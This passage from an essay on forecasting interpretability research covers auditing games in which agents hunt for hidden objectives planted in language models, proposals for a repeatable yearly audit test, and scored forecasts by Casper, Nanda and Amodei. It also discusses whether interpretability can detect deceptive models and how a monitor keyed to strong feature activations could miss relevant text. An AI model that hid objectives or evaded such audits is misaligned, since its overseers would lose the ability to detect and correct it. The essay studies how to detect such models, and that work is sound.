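The 37% comes from the basic AuditBench agent, which could only chat, so it doesn't measure any interpretability tool. The first and last figures are almost the same, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. The 2026 agent had a harder task because it couldn't search the training data, but it also had a newer language model and a more generous grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the grading rules because the 2025 grader had given too little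 credit to agents that found the objective through the model's internals.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative. NLAs added roughly ten percentage points when the agent had no training data, and the white-box tools in AuditBench added about seven on the easiest models. These two gains can't be compared, because the studies used different faults and investigators.

### A test that could run every year

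A yearly test would have to change one thing at a time. The organisers could keep a large set of faulty models secret, mix in sound ones, and hold the following fixed:

1. The way they plant and hide each fault, with several methods in every year's set.
2. The investigator's language model, instructions and computing budget, including the number of runs it may combine.
3. Access to the model's internals and training data.
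4. The number of guesses, the grading rules and the penalty for accusing a sound model.
5. The simpler methods that serve as a baseline, such as chatting and the best black-box tools.

Keeping the planted faults secret matters because language models learn from published papers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their investigator because it didn't know about the 2025 game. A later model may recognise the chocolate recipes at once. So the organisers would have to replace some of the faulty models every year and run the old tools on the replacements to check that the test hadn't become easier or harder.

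They would also need to test a current investigator alongside the fixed one. Otherwise they would learn how well new tools suit an outdated agent, which no developer would use. These invented results show how the two could be separated:

| Tool | Fixed investigator | Current investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 20% | 40% |
| Last year's tool | 25% | 42% |
| This year's tool | 30% | 45% |

In a hypothetical case, the headline success rate rises from 25% to 45% in a year. The new tool adds only five points over the old one with the fixed investigator and three with the current one, so most of the 20-point rise came from a better investigator. A forecaster of interpretability would look at the tool's smaller gains, while the 45% would matter to a developer who wants to know whether audits work.

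Researchers should check that a model shows its planted fault before they test tools on it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller models from the AuditBench collection, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its fault on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. If a model rarely shows its supposed fault, an investigator may find nothing because there is little to find.

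The set also has to contain many different faults. Running an agent 16 times on one model gives a good estimate of how often it finds that model's fault, but little evidence of how often it would find a different one. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 faults, so a tool's average can be noticeably higher just because the tool happens to suit two or three of those faults.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

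A perfectly repeatable test would still be misleading if planted faults were unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same harmless quirks into small models in seven ways. One quirk was to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the quirk was still much easier to detect with white-box tools in some models than in others.

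The usual method is to train a finished model further on the quirk alone. When the researchers instead included the quirk in the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, it was often harder to detect. Training a fresh model to imitate a quirky one generally made the quirk much harder to detect. The models were small and the quirks harmless, but the result suggests that the people who build an auditing game can unintentionally change the success rate through their choice of training method.

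However, more realistic models aren't always harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models from the same project. One tool, which translates activations directly into likely next words, revealed the planted fault more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge and chat ability. Damage from careless training can apparently hide a fault as well as expose it. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted fault otherwise behaves like the original.

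In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked about a short program and gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The error was caused by the misleading names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

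The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs. None of the three tools improved the predictions, and this held for agents built on models from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier to find because they stand out. A model with a secret word may represent that word in an unrelated conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. The tools typically detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. NLA explanations included this connection in 0.6% of the cases where the change to the prompt had an effect.

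This is strong evidence that success on planted faults doesn't carry over to explaining everyday mistakes. It is weaker evidence about hidden objectives, since a natural one might also show up where it doesn't belong. The researchers could only use behaviours whose causes they could confirm by editing a prompt, and developers need interpretability least in those cases.

Developers sometimes confirm the cause of a natural fault by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model had assumed the user was a native speaker of that language, and Anthropic's researchers then found training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues object that Claude Opus could have guessed this cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

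The yearly test could include solved cases like this one, as long as the organisers kept the answers secret and first checked whether an agent could guess them without the tool. There would be few such cases at first, and they would be biased towards faults that somebody had managed to explain.

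## How have dated forecasts of interpretability fared?

A few people have published predictions about interpretability that are specific enough to score, and most of them expected the tools to become useful sooner than they did. This is only weak evidence that people who follow the field are too optimistic in general, because there are very few such forecasts and several concern the same technique.

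### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, the critic who sorted interpretability work into five tiers, made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The paper came out on 21 May and described features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Casper checked his predictions against it the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024).

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
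|---|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the features look meaningful | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Running a model through its SAE removes abilities that the SAE's training data didn't cover | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
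| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that the data didn't contain | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Using an SAE to detect anomalies without extra training | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Training the model to withstand changes to SAE features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Making arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the features | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

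Casper was fairly sure of the first three things because other researchers had already done them. The other seven were closer to practical uses, and for most of them he wanted the SAE to beat a simpler alternative. As an anomaly detector, for example, it would have to beat an autoencoder without the sparsity penalty.

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it didn't do, where p was the probability he had given it. The total is therefore the number of things the paper did minus the sum of the probabilities, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. He concluded that the paper fell short of his expectations.

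This total shows how the paper did against expectations, but little about the forecaster's skill. Someone who gave all ten events a 30% chance would have scored exactly 0, the total for a paper that met expectations, without distinguishing nearly certain events from unlikely ones. The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, does separate the two forecasters. Casper's squared gaps add up to 0.2226, so his Brier score is about 0.022, compared with 0.21 for the uniform 30% forecast.

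Casper gave seven possible practical advances from the paper low probabilities, and none of them happened. He could forecast well and still be disappointed because the seven probabilities add up to exactly 1, so he expected about one advance, without knowing which.

The shortfall is also unsurprising, because if the seven events were independent, there was about a one in three chance that none would happen. They probably weren't independent, since several depended on whether Anthropic chose to compare SAEs with other methods at all, and that makes it more likely that none would happen. Casper's Brier score also benefited from some luck, since it would have averaged about 0.10 if his probabilities had been exactly right.

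Casper also judged his own forecasts, and one ruling had a large effect on the paper's score. A commenter, Zack M. Davis, asked why Anthropic's steering experiments didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that they were a good demonstration, but that the researchers had started from features they had found and chosen edits to match. He wanted them to start from someone else's list of edits, then compare SAEs with the many existing ways to change a model's behaviour. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE takes a lot of computing power before anyone can make an edit. If he had counted the experiments as fixing a harmful behaviour, the paper's total would have risen from −0.74 to +0.26, and his Brier score would have been 0.07, which is still good.

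### Did Anthropic oversell the paper?

Casper praised the experiments but was beginning to suspect Anthropic of "safety washing", or presenting the research as safety work partly to impress the press and governments. He objected to sweeping statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and to the lack of peer review. He also thought that Anthropic's publicity had contributed to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz falsely telling governments that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem.

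Several people defended Anthropic in the comments. Cody Rushing pointed out that Chris Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, and blamed the false claim on the investors. Neel Nanda agreed, saying more bluntly that the investment firm was lying to governments and had not been misled by Anthropic's hype. Casper called these points basically fair but still expected broad claims about SAEs to add to public confusion.

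Chris Leong defended Anthropic's work on different grounds. He argued that nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large model, and that independent researchers couldn't have tested this themselves, though they could run some of the missing comparisons. He said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on testing how robust the method was. Ten months later, Anthropic's first auditing game made some progress on this by comparing the SAE with an ordinary text search.

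Other commenters partly agreed with Casper. Ryan Greenblatt thought the research was useful but consistently overrated, which worried him because researchers in the field hope to detect subtle and dangerous faults. Aaron Scher found that some texts plainly about AI causing a catastrophe only weakly activated the feature for that subject, so a monitor that flagged only strong activations would miss them.

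The commenter sanxiyn compared the paper to a profitable company whose share price falls because investors had expected more. The comparison fits Casper's score of −0.74. The same paper would have scored higher if Casper had expected less of it, so a forecaster shouldn't use such a score as an indicator of progress.

### The same list, a year later

A paper published only 16 days after a forecast can't show how quickly a field moves. Manifold's question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* gave the whole field until 26 May 2025 and required a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The question's creator presumed the answer was no, allowed a few days for objections, and resolved it "no" on 2 June.

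Three of the ten had already happened, so "yes" required five of the remaining seven. In April 2025, with a month or two left, the price of "yes" on Manifold was still 16%. Casper's own probabilities imply a chance of less than one in a thousand if the events were independent. His probabilities were for a single paper, and a year of work across the whole field should achieve more, but 16% still looks too high. Fifteen people had traded by then. A trader who was sure of "no" would have had to stake 84 units of play money to win 16, so there was little reason to correct the price.

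The "no" is also less informative than it looks, because the answer would have been the same whether researchers had accomplished nothing new or four more of the ten. Casper had also written that two of the items, fine-tuning through an SAE and using one to remove abilities, wouldn't really be interpretability even if they worked. Forecasters would have learned much more from a question about how many of the ten would happen, with a separate judgement on each.

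### A more hopeful second list

In October 2024 Casper published eight new predictions, this time about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Seven roughly match items on his first list.

| Task | May 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | 60% |
| Detecting anomalies | 15% | 20% |
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that the data didn't contain | 5% | 15% |
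| Making arbitrary edits | 5% | 15% |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE | 20% | 15% |
| Training against changes to SAE features | 10% | 10% |
| Suppressing behaviours that the data didn't cover | 20% | 10% |

The probabilities for these seven tasks add up to 1.45, compared with 1.00 in May, even though every item now required the SAE to compete with a suitable baseline. The field's best-known critic had become more optimistic after a paper that disappointed him. Meanwhile, several groups had published demonstrations that he considered close to useful, and he kept hearing that others were working on engineering applications. The eighth item, a 20% chance of using SAEs to find new kinds of attack on a model, raised the total to 1.65.

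A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that the probabilities for the eight tasks, which totaled 1.65, should add up to well under 1 for a single paper. The team would probably publish a good result on any one task by itself instead of waiting for more. Its next paper might also be a scientific check on SAEs, a negative result, or an application that wasn't on the list. Casper replied that 1.65 did match his expectations, but he called the objection a good point and promised not to complain too much if the next paper did a single thing very well. Another commenter took the forecast to be about the next major paper, for which 1.65 seemed reasonable.

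The objection matters because the same progress can get different scores depending on how a company divides it among papers. Suppose a company accomplishes three of the eight tasks. If it reports all three in one paper, Casper's method gives that paper 3 − 1.65 = +1.35. If it reports each in a separate paper, the first one gets 1 − 1.65 = −0.65.

"The next paper" doesn't specify a date either, so the same forecast could cover three weeks or three years. A result that would be impressive after three weeks might be disappointing after three years. The DeepMind researcher recommended asking how likely each event was to happen by a particular day, and the commenter who had defended the total agreed. In March 2025, Google DeepMind did publish a negative result, in which SAEs did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests.

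### Would SAEs beat the baselines within a year?

Nanda had already posted a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people submit probabilities instead of placing bets. He asked whether anyone would beat the baselines on a downstream task within the next year using SAEs or another method of the same family. In October 2024 the forecast stood at 63%. Casper praised the question's rules, thought the figure surprisingly low, and said he would definitely bet on a higher one, partly because he thought Nanda and his collaborators were probably working on exactly this.

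Tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave mostly negative results. In the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAEs gave no overall advantage. Some earlier successes also looked less impressive once researchers tried simple alternatives. For example, deleting gendered words did well on the gender-bias task that Casper had admired. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that attempts to do useful work with SAEs generally failed to beat simpler methods, although the field has since revived.

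This research points to "no", but that is an interpretation of the evidence, not a Metaculus ruling. The answer depends heavily on how strictly a judge interprets "beat". SAEs won on some of the 113 datasets in the probing study, so a judge who accepted one favourable dataset could say "yes", while one who required a convincing advantage on a whole task would say "no". The judge's interpretation would therefore strongly affect the score of the 63% forecast, which has a squared error of 0.40 if the answer is "no" and 0.14 if it is "yes".

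Casper's reasoning deserves some scepticism regardless of how the question resolved. If a good team is working on something, the team presumably thinks it worth trying, but that is much weaker evidence that the attempt will succeed within a year, especially when the team is trying to find out whether a method works.

### Two hundred open problems

A broader forecast was based on a list of 200 concrete research questions that Nanda published in December 2022, with tables where people could record work on them. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) was a market on the share of problems that would have existing work listed in the tables by the end of 2024. When the market opened in July 2023, 12 problems (6%) had work listed. The market price later stood at 23%. The final count was 29 (14.5%), which the person who ran the market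 rounded down to 14%.

The title says "solved", but under the rules a problem counted if any work on it existed. Even a failed attempt could count, so the share of problems solved may be lower than 14%.

The figure may also be too low as a share of problems that researchers had worked on, because it depended on somebody updating the tables. Of the 29 problems counted, 28 appeared in both copies of the tables, but this doesn't show that the tables were complete, since an editor who lost interest would probably neglect both copies. The dates of the entries give more reason to doubt the count. The tables gained about 1.7 entries a month in the first seven months (12 in total) and one a month in the next 17, while the yearly number of interpretability papers on arXiv doubled. Researchers may have turned to other questions, particularly about SAEs, which became popular after Nanda wrote his list.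 They may also have worked on his problems without telling anyone who kept the tables. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to search the literature for each of the 171 problems without an entry.

A forecaster in 2023 therefore had to predict how fast researchers would make progress, whether they would care about these problems, and whether anyone would keep good records. Traders who put the share at 23% could have been right about the speed of progress and wrong about the other two.

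### Amodei's race and the 2027 target

The forecast with the most riding on it comes from Dario Amodei, because Anthropic's plans for testing models rely partly on it. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of the models. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems without understanding how they work. The essay contains two separate forecasts about the tools:

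1. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he calls an "MRI for AI".
2. Anthropic has a goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

If the "MRI for AI" arrives between April 2030 and April 2035, and the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" between 2026 and the end of 2027, the interpretability tools would come between two and nine years late. Amodei hoped that export controls on computer chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, some of which they could spend on interpretability. That would nearly close the smallest gap but make little difference to the largest. He adds that success isn't all-or-nothing, since every advance makes it easier to find some problems.

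The 2027 target makes sense as an earlier and easier stage. A tool that finds most problems in the models of 2027 could still miss rare ones, or stop working on more advanced systems. Amodei's evidence that such progress was possible was mainly that Anthropic had become better at describing models over the previous year, learning to identify millions of concepts and trace some of the steps in a model's reasoning. He also mentions the auditing game, but only as practical experience with methods that still needed scaling up.

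Anthropic's later results are well short of the target. In its May 2026 audits, agents with natural language autoencoders but without access to training data found the planted objective in 12% to 15% of runs. That autumn, Amodei called for slower AI development, partly to give interpretability more time. This suggests that the tools were not nearly ready, though the company has not necessarily given up on 2027.

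"Bet strongly" is also difficult to score because it could mean 75% or 95%. If the tools aren't reliable by April 2035, the squared gap would be 0.56 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. The range of five to ten years is in practice a ten-year forecast, because nobody could show that it was wrong before 2035.

### Nanda's lower expectations

Nanda has become less hopeful about fully understanding models. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one. He said it had been right to find out how far the ambitious approach could go, but that the approach "just hasn't worked out very well".

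Nanda's change of view is smaller than it may sound, because he now thinks success is more likely as well as less important. To use invented numbers, if he once saw a 5% chance of a benefit worth 100 units and now sees a 60% chance of one worth 8, the expected benefit has fallen only from 5 units to 4.8. He says people shouldn't respond by cutting investment in the field.

Nanda's view of the next five to ten years covers almost the same period as Amodei's bet. Wiblin suggested that people would understand models about as well as they understand human biology, knowing many parts well but having nothing close to a complete account, and Nanda called this a great summary. The two forecasts are partly compatible. Doctors diagnose many diseases without fully understanding the body, so an "MRI for AI" might work well on common faults even if researchers still didn't understand most of the network.

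Amodei's and Nanda's forecasts conflict over deception. Amodei says a "brain scan" of a model should detect tendencies to lie and seek power, among other things. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because too much of the model will remain unexplained and deception could be in that part. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues for using interpretability alongside black-box methods, for instance to strengthen tests that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. It objects when people treat interpretability as the only reliable way to detect deception because they hold black-box methods to a more rigorous standard.

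Amodei asks for a "high probability" of finding such faults, which is less than a guarantee. A tool that caught 90% of deceptive models might satisfy him but leave Nanda unwilling to call a model safe. People who cite one to rebut the other usually need to say what error rate they mean.

### How much are these forecasts worth?

Two more Manifold questions are still open. One, *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get via mechanistic interpretability*, covers 2028, and in July 2025 traders gave a 64% chance to $10 million or more. The other, which Eliezer Yudkowsky will judge, is about patterns unknown to researchers in 2006.

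| Question | Traders | Price | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least eight of Casper's ten by May 2025 | 18 | 16% in April 2025 | No |
| Share of Nanda's 200 problems with existing work by 2025 | 8 | 23% | 14% |
| $10 million or more from interpretability in 2028 | 16 | 64% in July 2025 | Due in 2030 |
| An internal pattern unfamiliar in 2006, by the end of 2026 | 789 | 26% in May 2026 | Due after December 2026 |

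The prices in the first three rows reflect the opinions of very few people, possibly only the last one or two to trade. The stakes also gave traders little incentive to spend an evening reading papers, since the most successful trader on the 200 problems made a profit of only 24 units of play money.

Yudkowsky's question, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, has plenty of traders, but they have to predict his judgement as well as the research. The rules give some guidance. Researchers once found where a model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower and changed the model so that it placed the tower in Rome. This wouldn't count, because early AI programs could store facts of that kind. Finding a well-known statistical method inside a language model wouldn't count either. A finding has to help explain an ability that older programs lacked, such as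 talking like a person. Many possible findings fall between these examples, and more traders wouldn't make it clearer how Yudkowsky would judge them.

One of the revenue question's examples is a consultant who produces evidence for regulators that an insurer's AI doesn't discriminate by race. A company could earn $50 million from such work without having any tool that finds deception. If an AI company used interpretability to improve its own products, the person judging the question would have to guess how much of the revenue to credit to interpretability.

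So the record contains few independent tests. Casper's two lists, the market on the first of them and Nanda's Metaculus question all depend mainly on whether SAEs would soon become useful. The 200 problems are a second, partly separate test. Forecasters were too optimistic on both, but if they were equally likely to err in either direction each time, that would happen by chance one time in four. The disappointments with SAEs are a good reason to be careful about the next promising technique in its first year, but they are weak evidence about whether other kinds of tools will be reliable by 2030.

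### Turning the 2027 target into a question

Even careful rules can produce odd results. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, gives the example of a question on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power. The rules also counted him as out of power if something prevented him from fulfilling his duties, which, read literally, might include missing a key meeting because he was stuck in a lift for half an hour. Anthropic's target has no rules at all, so its gaps are much larger.

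"By 2027" could mean the first day of the year or the last. "Most" and "reliably" can also come apart. Suppose there are 14 kinds of fault. One tool finds each of them in 55% of attempts. Another finds eight of them every time and never finds the other six, so its average is 57%. The averages are nearly the same, but only the second tool reliably detects most of the faults. A question that anyone could settle might read: "By 31 December 2027, will a published test show that investigators using a model's internals can identify at least 8 of 14 kinds of hidden fault, each in at least 15 of 16 attempts?" It would need these rules:

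1. People outside the company under test plant the faults in a model that a leading developer released in 2027, and keep them secret until the test is over.
2. Investigators may be people or AI agents. They give one answer per attempt, and a panel named in advance decides whether it describes the fault.
3. The investigators also examine 20 sound models and accuse no more than two of them.
4. The same investigators, working without the model's internals, reach the 15-out-of-16 standard on no more than five kinds of fault.
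5. If nobody publishes such a test by the deadline, the question is void.

The numbers 14 and 16 come from AuditBench, so researchers already know that a test of this size is practical. Fifteen out of 16 is a demanding standard, because a tool that finds a fault 95% of the time would still fall short on that fault in about one in five sets of attempts. But the target includes the word "reliably", and a tool can fail on six kinds of fault and still pass. The fourth rule matters because the best AuditBench agents used black-box tools. Without it, an agent that was good at questioning the model could meet a target that is supposed to be about interpretability.

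Judging by the results so far, the answer will probably be "no". Agents using the best AuditBench tools averaged 58%, even with ten guesses allowed. A forecaster could reasonably predict faster progress than the trend, since investigators may improve quickly, but would need to explain how the tools could get from 58% to near-certainty on most faults in about a year.

The fifth rule prevents a "no" from meaning only that nobody ran the test. But it also means that the question could be dropped without anyone noticing, so forecasters should also ask whether anyone will publish such a test by the deadline. If a forecaster put that at 30%, and the chance of passing at 10% if a test is published, the chance of a published pass by the end of 2027 would be 3%. The most likely outcome, at 70%, would be that nobody had published a test.

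## Why are breakthroughs in a young field hard to predict?

A much better method could raise auditing agents' success rate from 58% to nearly 100% within a year. Interpretability researchers have changed their leading method about three times since 2020. Before each change, they had a fair idea of which problem was limiting their progress but knew much less about what would solve it or how well the solution would last.

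### What researchers expected before each change

According to Amodei, the conventional wisdom for decades was that nobody could understand neural networks from the inside. Chris Olah's group began in 2020 by studying the neurons and circuits of image models, but almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 Google model, made sense. One neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars became the standard example of the problem.

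In 2022 researchers at Anthropic tried changing the networks instead. With a new design, a person could quickly suggest a meaning for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, though the design may have made some of the other neurons even harder to interpret.

In May 2023, Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* treated superposition as the problem to solve first and described what he hoped would become possible afterwards. Less than five months later, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding" and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Olah identified the right problem shortly before a method made progress on it, but he was unusually well placed to do so because his own team was developing the method.

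Expectations then rose quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that tens of millions of dollars went into the field. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were extracting different features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

In July 2024, Olah wrote *The Next Five Hurdles* for Anthropic's monthly research update. He thought there had been very significant progress on superposition, so it was a good time to list the remaining hurdles to understanding networks mechanistically. He was optimistic about them because they were relatively unexplored and didn't block one another.

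In the same update, Olah explained why he was unsure how far SAEs could go. His team had extracted 13 million features from a Claude model, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But the model also contained information about individual coffee shops and street corners, perhaps a hundred or more per neighbourhood, which suggested that at least a hundred times as many features were missing. Finding them might require SAEs orders of magnitude more efficient, and Olah was very unsure whether anyone could build such SAEs.

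Superposition was also less settled than he had hoped. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson still described it as the source of two primary challenges. The first is that neurons have several meanings. The second is that two features that never occur in the same text can appear to have a strong connection, because a network passes all its features through a limited number of dimensions. This second problem would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of features.

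Attribution graphs, which became prominent in early 2025, were the easiest change to foresee. They show how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer, as in the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They were a natural next step after SAEs because they build on learned features. Eight months earlier, Olah had written that researchers could already make a real start on "neural network biology", the study of what a network's parts do together.

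The next change was harder to predict. In August 2025, Goodfire and Anthropic organised a meeting called "Interpretability: the next 5 years" and invited participants to write short discussion documents. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) expected anyone responsible for judging a model's risk to rely mainly on behavioural tests in the near term, with interpretability as a serious long-term investment. He still had no safety success story to cite. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, for example, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without examining any circuits. Potts wanted deeper theory and more concrete improvements to models, but didn't say which method would provide them.

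Nine months later, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) made it possible to read activations as ordinary text. Forerunners of this idea were already available when Potts wrote his document. Barez and colleagues describe Patchscopes, which uses a model's own language ability to explain its intermediate results, and LatentQA, which trains a language model to put activations into words. But it was hard to tell which of the many methods then in development would matter most.

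Older methods also remain in use after a new one arrives. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, advertised NLAs as new on its home page alongside an updated circuit tracer, and it had added SAEs for Qwen3-32B in May 2026. The count of three major changes in the field is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

### The return to neurons

Researchers adopted SAEs because they believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for this belief. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped produce that evidence as a co-author of the 2020 paper on circuits.

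Cammarata had seen the images for the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times. When he finally spent a few seconds asking what single thing it might detect, he saw a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

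Cammarata attributes the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 mostly to the network's design. With later improvements to the design, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks learned broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated concepts together, as they should have if superposition were the explanation.

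In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons in a language model. He now estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that the 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL and that Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model have one main meaning.

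The sampling error on that 70% is only about four percentage points either way, but the essay's definition of "one meaning" is a bigger source of doubt. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees this as one job with later extensions, but a stricter judge could count two. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda finds the definition too loose.

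Two studies from November 2026 depend less on that choice. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but this was a fairly easy test because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, word-by-word predictions of a neuron's activity recovered 73% of the performance that the model lost without the neuron. The researchers still found some neurons with several unrelated meanings.

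In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) revisited the three reasons researchers had given up on neurons. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it.

| Reason for giving up on neurons | What Shone and Dunlap found |
|---|---|
| A neuron responds to unrelated inputs | It adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |
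| Concepts change form between layers | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | They are, but the neurons generally represent related concepts |

One neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the Gospels. This makes more sense given that it adds "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

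A close reader could have noticed earlier signs. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that neurons could describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features, and Tigges and colleagues cite studies of neurons from most years since 2021. But paper counts and benchmark scores did not indicate that someone would soon re-examine a famous picture and notice a V in it.

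Experts disagree about whether this was a breakthrough, even afterwards. An OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi thought it might go down as a major moment in scientific history, while Nanda called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers could understand many neurons and still miss what they do in combination. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether the results apply to commercial models with unpublished designs. A forecasting question about the next breakthrough would need a resolution criterion that doesn't rely on experts agreeing.

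### Three changes in six years

Suppose that SAEs, attribution graphs and descriptions in words are the three major changes of the past six years. That is an average of 0.5 a year. If changes occur independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one more in the next two years is

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × years) = 1 − e^(−0.5 × 2) = 63%

But a much lower or higher rate could also have produced three changes. A 95% interval leaves out the rates that would make the observed count very surprising. It runs from about 0.10 changes a year, at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more in six years, to about 1.46 a year, at which there would be the same chance of seeing three or fewer. Across that interval, the chance of another change within two years ranges from 19% to 95%.

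The result also depends on what counts as a major change.

| Changes counted | Number | Rate per year | Chance of another within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs only | 1 | 0.004 to 0.93 | 1% to 84% |
| SAEs, attribution graphs and descriptions in words | 3 | 0.10 to 1.46 | 19% to 95% |
| These three and the return to neurons | 4 | 0.18 to 1.71 | 30% to 97% |

More data would narrow the range only slowly. After 60 years at the same pace, with 30 major changes, the range would still be 49% to 76%.

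The rate of breakthroughs may not be constant either. About three and a half years passed between the start of the circuits programme and Anthropic's first SAE paper, then a year and a half until attribution graphs, and then about 14 months until NLAs. This could mean that breakthroughs are coming faster, which would make sense in a field that now publishes many times more papers each year. But even at a constant rate, three gaps would get successively shorter by chance one time in six. The rate could also fall if researchers have already found the easier ideas.

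The changes are also not independent. Attribution graphs needed a way to find features, so progress with SAEs made them more likely. When one discovery leads to others, changes come in clusters, and six years might happen to cover a busy period or a quiet one. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the interval.

### Could other fields supply more cases?

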